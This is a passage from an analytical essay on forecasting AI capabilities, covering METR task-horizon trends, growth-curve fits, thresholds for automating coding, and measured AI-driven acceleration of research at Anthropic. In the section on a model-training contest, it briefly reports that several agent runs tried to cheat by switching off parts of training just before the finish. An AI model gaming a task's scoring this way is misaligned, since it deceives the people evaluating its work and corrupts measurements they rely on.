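where a0 and h0 are the starting levels of the AI and the person, and a and h are their rates of improvement. This crossing time serves as the AI's horizon. Suppose the AI starts four points ahead and the person gains two points an hour. If the AI gains one point an hour, the horizon is four hours. At 1.5 points it is eight hours, at 1.75 it is 16, and at two it is infinite. If the AI's rate rises steadily by a quarter of a point each year, the first of these doublings takes two years, the next takes one, and the horizon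 is infinite after four.

The reader objected that performance doesn't rise in a straight line. Gains from extra computing time usually shrink and eventually stop, and METR measures AIs with a fixed budget. The toy model also depends on the gap between the rates closing completely. If the gap only halves each year, the horizon doubles each year forever.

The same condition matters in a model that produces plain exponential growth. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task as n independent steps, each of which fails with probability ε. An AI that must succeed with probability q can then complete

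n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

steps. At an error rate of 1%, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles it. Errors typically fall as a power of compute, so when compute grows exponentially the error rate shrinks by a constant proportion each year. It never reaches zero, and the horizon grows exponentially without end.

In both models, the horizon is inversely proportional to a shortcoming of the AI. The horizon grows exponentially if the shortcoming shrinks by a constant proportion in each period, and superexponentially if the shortcoming can reach zero on a finite date. Reaching zero on the intrinsic definition would require an error rate of exactly zero, which is hard to believe, but on the human-relative definition the AI only has to stop being worse than people at long tasks, which is much easier to imagine.

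METR's standard horizon isn't the task length at which AI and human success curves cross, however. *Beyond The Last Horizon* notes that by METR's method people had a horizon of only about an hour, because many gave up on long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses an estimate that does use the crossing point. The success curve of Claude Opus 4.5 meets that of METR's human participants only at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point falls to 35.9 minutes. When two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either one moves their crossing point a long way. The 444-billion-minute figure is therefore weak evidence that AIs have caught up with people. Its sensitivity to human performance is good evidence that a human-relative horizon needs better human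 measurements.

The forecasters prefer their definition because nobody has defined the intrinsic one precisely and because METR measures human time. The choice is reasonable, but it only determines whether an infinite horizon is possible. Under either definition, ten work-years is finite, and the horizon could reach it before the trend bends noticeably.

### Whether failures become rarer as a task goes on

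The model of independent steps assumes that every mistake is fatal and that mistakes are as likely late in a task as early on. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better than this model predicts. Long tasks would also be easier than the model predicts, as the argument from shared skills suggests, if the agent's failure rate fell as a task continued.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate explained METR's data well. Each AI then has a half-life, a task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its chance of success halves again for every further half-life. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes how later analyses changed this picture. They fitted the curve

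S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where S is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. A κ of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower κ suggests one that falls. The fits gave 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in 2026 that AI agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that success curves alone cannot support this conclusion. Suppose an AI's failure rate is constant throughout each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and half have one of ten hours. Its average success rate is 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The curve flattens because success on the harder kind has already fallen almost to zero, while success on the easier kind declines slowly. This makes failures seem to become rarer during a task.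 Repeated runs of the same tasks are needed to tell whether the failure rate really falls during a task or the tasks just differ in difficulty.

### Fits to the newer data

Jonas Moss compared four growth curves in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He used METR's 2026 data, including GPT-5.2, and estimated the AIs' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. He modeled ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law or an S-curve that levels off. A straight line in ability means the horizon grows exponentially. All four curves fit the data with nearly identical accuracy, but they lead to very different forecasts.

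| Growth of ability | One month of work at 50% | 125 years at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

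(Mean dates, with 95% intervals in brackets.)

The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for when AI can do tasks that take people one month, and two and a half years apart for tasks that take 125 years. Moss warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the time people need for each task as exactly known. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, as the AI 2027 curve does. The data hardly moved his estimate of that date from the range he had assumed beforehand, so they contain almost no information about it.

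The power law allowed doubling times to shrink or grow, and the fit ruled out the version in which they grow. A later slowdown is still possible, because the S-curve fits just as well and can stay nearly straight for years before levelling off.

When Moss added the older models, a kink appeared around the start of the newer data that a single smooth curve does not follow well. He thought two straight lines joined around the release of o1 in late 2024 looked better than one, but he did not fit them. The kink is only mild evidence that the slope changed once, because Moss's fit combined two versions of METR's data. In a comment, Thomas Kwa of METR guessed that the best fits for the whole period since 2019 would be a straight line and a power law that bends slightly upward.

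*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) forecasts that growth in AI ability will slow, contrary to the trend in METR's chart. It divides progress into base models and reasoning, the longer thinking that o1 introduced, and fits an S-curve to each. In this fit, base models passed their inflection point, after which growth slows, just after o1's preview appeared in September 2024. It projects that reasoning will approach its own inflection point in the near future, and that ability will then level off. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a similar case using a single S-curve, with an inflection point already in the past.

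Titotal objected to an earlier S-curve that the data can't determine where growth will level off until it has clearly slowed, and the same objection applies here. New measurements also count against an early plateau. On the usual symmetrical S-curve, the ceiling is twice the height of the inflection point. If the horizon had passed that point by Opus 4.5, when it was about five hours, it should level off below ten. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 a few months later was 12 hours, although some of its alternative methods gave little more than five.

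The difficulty curve that Nguyen and Fithian estimated tests the argument from shared skills more directly. If longer tasks need few new skills, the curve should level off as tasks get longer. It is flat from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises without leveling off again, so METR's tasks give no evidence that extending the horizon gets easier between 30 minutes and 30 hours. Lifland expects the main effect only at horizons of weeks or months, so this is stronger evidence against doublings speeding up early than against their speeding up later.

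### Telling a bend from a change of slope

After a one-time change of slope, the doubling time falls once and then stays constant, whereas with inherent superexponential growth it keeps falling as the horizon lengthens. The two are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the doubling time starts at four months and effective compute grows steadily. In the first year, the horizon doubles three times if growth is exponential and 3.3 times if each doubling takes 8% less time than the last (d = 0.92). The horizons then differ by about a fifth, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for any one model. After two years, the horizon has doubled six times under exponential growth and 7.8 times under superexponential growth, a difference of more than threefold. If the comparison started in spring 2026, it would become informative around 2028, or somewhat earlier if forecasters combined many models.

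If doublings start to get shorter only at horizons of weeks, as Lifland expects, the change will take longer to observe. At four months per doubling, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would reach one working week in the summer of 2027. Measuring the change at that length also requires reliable human times for very long tasks, and METR has only estimates for most of its longer tasks. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has warned that if those estimates are consistently too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025.

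Comparisons between fields don't require waiting for long horizons. If doublings get easier because the horizon is longer, fields with short horizons should still have slow doublings. The horizon for operating a computer by sight is five to seven doublings behind the one for software, so with d at 0.9, its doubling time should be about twice as long. METR found broadly similar rates, which fit a general improvement in training better than a speedup tied to the horizon. The comparison is rough, because progress in using a computer by sight depends heavily on perception.

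Success rates on the longest tasks would also help show whether an AI is approaching an infinite horizon. If it is, its success rate should stop falling as tasks get longer, or even rise, while still above 80%. A success curve that only shifts towards longer tasks without changing shape is not evidence of this, however fast it shifts.

Doublings could be getting faster because each is inherently easier than the last or because AI is speeding up research, and telling these apart requires a second measure of progress. The forecasters expect the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score without converting them into human time, to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If AI is speeding up research, the index and the horizon should both accelerate over time, but a chart of the logarithm of the horizon against the index should stay straight. That chart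 should curve upward if doublings are getting inherently easier.

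## How long a task horizon is long enough

A forecast needs an end point as well as a curve. Nobody has measured that end point, because nobody has built an AI that can do all of a company's coding, and the tasks that would test such an AI are very expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Fifty one-month tasks would cost about five times as much, and nobody could time people on ten-year tasks. So forecasters have had to judge what coding at an AI company demands and how closely METR's tasks resemble it.

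### Where the three thresholds come from

Lifland's estimate of the required horizon, now ten work-years, started at six months. He and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI that can do as good a job as all the programmers at an AI company combined. Lifland reasoned that an AI could automate large coding projects if it could fairly consistently finish projects that take people six months. He thought a horizon under a week was very unlikely to be enough, and his 80% interval ran from one week to 12 years.

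The six months is how long real work would take the best people with strong incentives. To use METR's trend, Lifland had to convert that figure to METR's scale, and he saw two reasons to raise it. First, METR's tasks leave out some of the difficulties of real projects. He guessed that the most important was poor feedback, since METR's tasks come with a clear goal and a program that scores the result. Second, METR's human times are longer than the best people would need, because the people it timed were competent but not the best, were not always experts in the field, and did not know the code. He cited the finding that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff, although he expected this gap to shrink on long tasks, where a newcomer has time to learn. He also saw a reason to lower the threshold, since some of METR's scoring programs are unrealistically strict. Lifland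 weighed all this by intuition and arrived at ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years.

The conversion multiplied the threshold by 20, which adds 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at 4.5 months per doubling. It also made the threshold much less certain. His interval spans a factor of 600 for real work and 15,000 for METR's tasks.

Lifland's other model, the benchmarks-and-gaps method, provides a rough check on the ten-year threshold. It requires only about 90 hours on tidy tasks, then adds time separately for large codebases, vague goals and the other gaps. His medians for these gaps, excluding cost and speed, add up to 18 months. Going from 90 hours to ten work-years takes 7.8 doublings, or 23 months even at the three months per doubling that he expected by then. The ten-year threshold therefore allows somewhat more time for the messiness of real work than his separate gap estimates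 do. The comparison is loose, because the 90-hour figure assumes top experts' completion times and both numbers come from Lifland's own judgment.

The people METR timed have a horizon of only about 90 minutes when measured the way METR measures AIs, although professional programmers routinely finish much longer projects. Jurkovic therefore thought an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its horizon reached 90 minutes. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues. His median estimate of the horizon needed was 1.5 months, and he considered ten years a sensible upper bound.

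The human figure is a good reason to distrust METR's scale as an absolute measure of ability, but a weaker reason to set a low threshold. The human horizon is short partly because many people gave up on long tasks, while an AI can work on a task to the end and still get it wrong. Jurkovic was also forecasting a superhuman coder, which has to do every coding task that the best engineer can do. His conclusion describes a lesser achievement, because an AI that automates large parts of the work with some help may leave the hardest parts to people.

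METR used its one-month threshold for a more modest claim. Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, and only if their results carried over to real software work. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many readers misread this as a forecast of AI that could replace most workers within five years. METR also set its threshold at a 50% success rate, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic required 80%.

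### How reliable the AI must be

In METR's 2025 data, the task horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of the horizon at 50%, a difference of 2.3 doublings. At that ratio, METR's threshold of one month at 50% is equivalent to about 33 working hours at 80%. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months at 80% is more than seven times as long.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon differs between models. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists 50% and 80% horizons of 92 and 20 minutes for o3, and of 137 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, or ratios of 4.6 and 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. If horizons double every seven months, that ratio means 80% success comes 24 months after 50% success, instead of 16. If they double every four months, it comes 14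 months after, instead of nine. Estimates for single models are too uncertain to show whether the ratio is rising.

Lifland chose the 80% success rate by comparing AIs with people, not by asking how many failures an employer would accept. METR's task lengths come from successful human attempts, and the forecast requires the AI to finish at least as quickly and cheaply as people do. A person of equal skill would fall short about half the time, so an AI as well-rounded as the best people would need a success rate somewhat below 50%. Current AIs are much less well-rounded, and when they fail a task, giving them ten times as long seldom helps. For them, Lifland thought the required rate might be above 90%. He expected a superhuman coder to fall in between and settled on 80%, partly because METR already reported time horizons at that rate.

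The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. He adds that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR's success curve gives a rough idea of how much shorter the horizon would be under a stricter standard. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β in the formula is 0.86, and the horizons for other success rates can be calculated from it.

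| Success rate | Horizon compared with the 50% horizon | Extra doublings | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times shorter | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 13 times shorter | 3.7 | 26 months | 15 months |
| 95% | 31 times shorter | 4.9 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 99% | about 200 times shorter | 7.7 | 54 months | 31 months |

The lower rows are probably too pessimistic. For a model with a 50% horizon of 50 minutes, about what Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, this curve gives 90% success on four-minute tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that models at the time had almost 100% success on tasks shorter than four minutes.

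How reliable the AI needs to be depends on who checks its work. A commenter on Marcus's essay pointed out that 50% success is transformative for a researcher who reviews every result and discards the failures, but a disaster for a product shipped straight to customers. An automated coder would fall between these cases because no human programmers would review its code, but automatic tests and other copies of the AI could catch some of its mistakes.

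### Making the AI fast and cheap

The superhuman coder also has to be fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed four months for this. Lifland first estimated that it would take about seven months for an AI that starts at human cost and speed. He based this on the price of a given level of AI performance, which had been falling by a median of 50-fold a year, and on the cost on RE-Bench, which fell tenfold in four months. The forecasters then cut the estimate roughly in half because AIs on METR's tasks were already perhaps five to ten times cheaper than people on average, and about five times faster.

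In December 2025 Lifland found a mistake in the first step. The definition requires 30 times as many agents as engineers, each working 30 times as fast, but he had reasoned about the agents' cost and speed instead of their number and speed. He treats one agent working at 30 times the speed as equivalent to 900 working in parallel, so the target is 30 × 900 = 27,000 workers for each engineer. At that target, the RE-Bench trend gives nine months and the price trend gives 22 months. Halving these as before would change the four-month allowance to 4 to 11 months.

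METR has since tried building cost into the threshold. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and people achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work. METR considers its estimate of the cost of human work very uncertain. The contest also rewards new ideas, which the definition of a superhuman coder does not require.

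### How METR's tasks differ from real work

Kwa and colleagues named five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, which Nathan Witkin quotes at length in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task in the study. The AI never has to deal with other agents, seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a single mistake. Its environment typically changes only when the AI acts on it. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces goals can change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the job was done well.

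METR scored its longer tasks for messiness on a scale up to 16. Second Thoughts reports that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin argues that METR should have made its results on the messier half of the tasks the headline, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of them. Those success rates probably reflect the length of the tasks as well as their messiness. Jurkovic read METR's data as showing a best success rate of about 60% on messy tasks shorter than an hour and about 10% on longer ones.

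Jurkovic also used these data to estimate how far messy work lags behind tidy work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60% on short messy tasks 15 months after a version of GPT-4 passed that level on tidier ones. For longer tasks, the lag was seven months. Kwa and colleagues found fairly consistent trends at different levels of messiness. A steady lag would delay the forecast date without changing the doubling time. But METR's task set includes no very messy tasks, so its data can't establish that the lag stays steady on real projects.

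Witkin's most serious criticism is of how METR measured the time humans need for each task. METR used 286 successful attempts, roughly three per task, by engineers recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. If the engineers took twice as long as they needed, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, and the forecast date moves later by one doubling time. The doubling time itself would be wrong only if they wasted proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones.

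Another objection is to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all, which *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, calls a flawed premise. *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take people days to read, yet cannot do some jobs that take people well under an hour. AI's time horizon therefore varies by orders of magnitude between kinds of task.

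METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are stronger evidence against the early arrival of an AI researcher than against the early arrival of a superhuman coder, because the definition of a superhuman coder covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

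### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do on their researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks the company's researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had to step in at least once.

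In November OpenAI published an update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models, the sort of work a superhuman coder would have to do. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

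These results count against the strongest version of Jurkovic's argument. The longest 50% time horizon on METR's tasks passed 90 minutes in 2025, and in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam converted such data into 80% horizons. He got 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He got about nine minutes for Google, from a single chart released with its Gemini Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend. Naam compared both figures with METR's 80% horizon, extrapolated to newer models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where about five points correspond to a doubling of the horizon. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

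Those ratios imply benchmark horizons of about nine and six hours, though these are extrapolations, not METR measurements. The 3.1 hours reported for Claude Mythos Preview is only 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although OpenAI's researchers were probably using stronger models by October. Familiarity with the code could also explain much of the gap. METR found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. If OpenAI's time estimates assume people who know the code, that difference would leave only a factor of two to seven unexplained.

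Lifland had already allowed for a factor of 20. Replacing it with 33 or 41 raises his threshold from ten work-years to 16 or 20, which delays his date by only three to five months at 4.5 months per doubling. Naam grants that the AI 2027 forecasters expected a gap and said so, and that METR knows its tasks are tidier than real work. (He also calculates that the AI 2027 scenario overestimated real task lengths more than 100-fold, but that figure includes the scenario's overly fast growth.)

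A 33-fold gap weakens the case for the lower thresholds far more. Jurkovic's 250 hours on METR's tasks would correspond to less than eight hours of real work. It is hard to see how an AI that is reliable only on tasks that take up to one working day could replace a company's best engineers.

### A constant gap or a widening one

A constant gap between benchmark and real horizons has the same effect as a higher required horizon. A 33-fold gap adds five doublings, which take 20 months at four months per doubling or 35 months at seven. If the gap is widening, each remaining doubling takes longer for the real horizon than for the benchmark one. Naam believes the gap is widening fast, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew so slowly between June and October.

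OpenAI's four published percentages allow a rough check. A success curve of METR's kind, drawn through the two points for each month with task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric middles of the two ranges), gives these horizons:

| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

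At 50% success, the real horizon doubled only a little more slowly than METR's, which has recently doubled about every three to four months. At 80% it hardly grew, because the success curve became flatter. But the 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond the two data points and are very sensitive to them. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, with a doubling time of less than five months. Naam had data on more task lengths and more months, so his finding of slow growth at 80% deserves more weight than this calculation.

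According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November update, OpenAI warns that staff may also have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If researchers handed over harder tasks of the same length, the success rates understate the agents' progress, and the gap could appear to widen when it had not. METR gives all models largely the same tasks, so this problem affects its trend less.

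But there are reasons to expect some widening. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and warns that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better at real work, but not how much better. If so, there is no reason to assume that doubling the benchmark horizon doubles the real one.

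A forecaster can avoid the conversion by starting from the horizon on real work. Lifland's original requirement of six months is 11.9 doublings from Naam's figure of 16 minutes in October 2026. Without research speedup, the real-work horizon would reach six months in autumn 2030 at four months per doubling, in autumn 2031 at five, and in 2045 at 19. Lowering the requirement to 1.5 months would remove two doublings, which would bring the date forward by eight months at the fastest of these rates and by more than three years at the slowest.

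## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The dates at the end of the last section assume that AI never speeds up its own development. In the corrected AI 2027 model, this speedup shortens Lifland's forecast wait by about a third. In 2025 forecasters had to guess how large the speedup was. In 2026 an AI company let outsiders look for it in internal data, but they measured only how fast the company's models improve and had to judge how much of that improvement AI had caused.

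### From faster coding to faster progress

AI that doubles a programmer's speed doesn't double the pace of AI progress. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes them five times as fast at it. A week's work now takes 68% of a week, so they get 1.47 times as much done. But they still need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines the two inputs with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

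software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute doesn't change, 1.47 times the labour makes algorithms improve 1.24 times as fast. Better algorithms account for half of all progress in the AI 2027 model, so a fivefold gain in coding makes overall progress 12% faster.

| Coding speed | Research labour | Algorithmic progress | All progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.13 times | 1.07 times |
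| 5 times | 1.47 times | 1.24 times | 1.12 times |
| Instant | 1.67 times | 1.32 times | 1.16 times |

(Calculated from the formula, with coding at 40% of research time and compute unchanged.)

The example is probably too pessimistic, because researchers write more code when coding takes less time. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes an Anthropic researcher's account of experiments that people used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. AI also helps with work other than coding. But researchers who try more ideas need more compute to test them.

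Good ideas also get harder to find, so in Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms, a one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress only for a while. Progress can stay at twice its old pace only if AI's contribution to research keeps growing.

### The forecasters' starting point

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that in early 2025 AI was already making algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast as they would have without it. Their evidence was thin, because Jurkovic's estimate of a 3% to 30% gain from the tools of 2022 to 2024 was a judgment.

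Titotal's backcast showed that the uncorrected formula was inconsistent with this estimate. The corrected formula, run backwards along Lifland's exponential path, gives a gain of about 1% in early 2022 and 5% in early 2024. Those values are plausible, though at or below the low end of Jurkovic's range. The backcast is a good check for gross errors, but it can't confirm the later part of the curve, because a formula that starts with a speed multiplier near 1 will give small past gains whatever it predicts for 2027.

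### Two experiments with experienced programmers

METR tested the first step of the chain, the time saved on tasks, in a randomized trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the programmers could use AI for. Most of the programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

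The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect on work at AI companies. The programmers in the trial knew their large, mature codebases extremely well and had little to gain from an assistant without that knowledge, whereas AI researchers often write short, disposable programs for experiments. AI could therefore have slowed these programmers down and still sped up AI research by the 10% that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed.

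METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was larger than it measured. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Timing had also become unreliable, because some people ran several agents at once and did other things while they waited. METR concluded that AI probably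 helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that it could not establish how much more from its data.

### AI working alone

METR measured expenditure horizons using a model-training contest, which tests the whole chain on one small research problem. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements. METR let AI agents continue from a recent record and spend up to $10,000 per run.

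According to The Decoder, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speedup once METR had removed random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable, but most only adjusted settings. Several runs included attempts to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

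The best agent kept up with people only on budgets of up to $3,300, whereas METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of effort into the contest. The agents also started after others had found the easy improvements, and METR did not test the strongest models of mid-2026. More importantly, the agents worked alone, and a researcher who picks the promising ideas and leaves the coding to AI might do much better than a person or an agent alone. METR considers an experiment on such pairs hard to organise.

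Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research AI does. Its model Claude did almost none of this work from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

If AI did a quarter of researchers' work without needing supervision, they could do 1.33 times as much. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithms would then improve 1.17 times as fast, and overall progress would be 1.09 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with the other three quarters of the work, or smaller, if the quarter consists of jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

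### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of AI progress, the last step of the chain, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, surveys, and Anthropic's estimates of how efficient its algorithms had become. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

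METR built its public case on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, the relevant date was the day most employees could use them. Three such models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

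Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa points out, it doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, which matter more.

| Choice of data or method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
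| Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| One-time jump for Claude Mythos | about 1.4 times |

Most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about as well as METR's main analysis did. The fall to 1.4 in the fourth row has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggest, which would mean the old slope was steeper than it looks, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

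The last row comes from an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, which 80,000 Hours summarises. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If the line allows for that jump, its slope changes less. Todd raised the same possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, soon after Mythos appeared. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large, and Anthropic could not repeat such an increase with every model. Todd also thought that Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors.

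Results from new models could distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change of slope, because progress returns to the old rate after a jump. The three internal models stayed on the faster trend line, so METR found a lasting change more plausible. The newsletter writer thezvi similarly argues that someone who looks only at released models can still see a single step at Mythos, with the same pace before and after.

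Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. The judgment also depends on evidence the public can't see, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

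The public evidence alone therefore supports a wider range than METR's, with more weight on the low end. Some acceleration is well supported, since every row of the table is above 1. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate only for readers who trust METR's report that the unpublished evidence strengthens the case.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but described this figure as a substantially uncertain judgment. By this estimate, if progress is twice as fast overall, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

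METR argues largely by elimination. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it in late 2025, and METR thinks such causes played a large part then, but they explain less well why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since Claude became able to write code alone for hours at about the time the acceleration began. But Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed, and one of them named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

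Staff impressions add little evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these votes as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already given little weight to a staff survey in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's own trial is the clearest example of that difficulty.

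The poll results are less absurd than they seem, though. For AI to make all progress 1.8 times as fast, algorithms have to improve 2.6 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, this takes 5.7 times as much research labour if there is no extra compute for experiments. The twelvefold figure is about double that, so METR could still be right if employees are exaggerating their gains by a factor of two.

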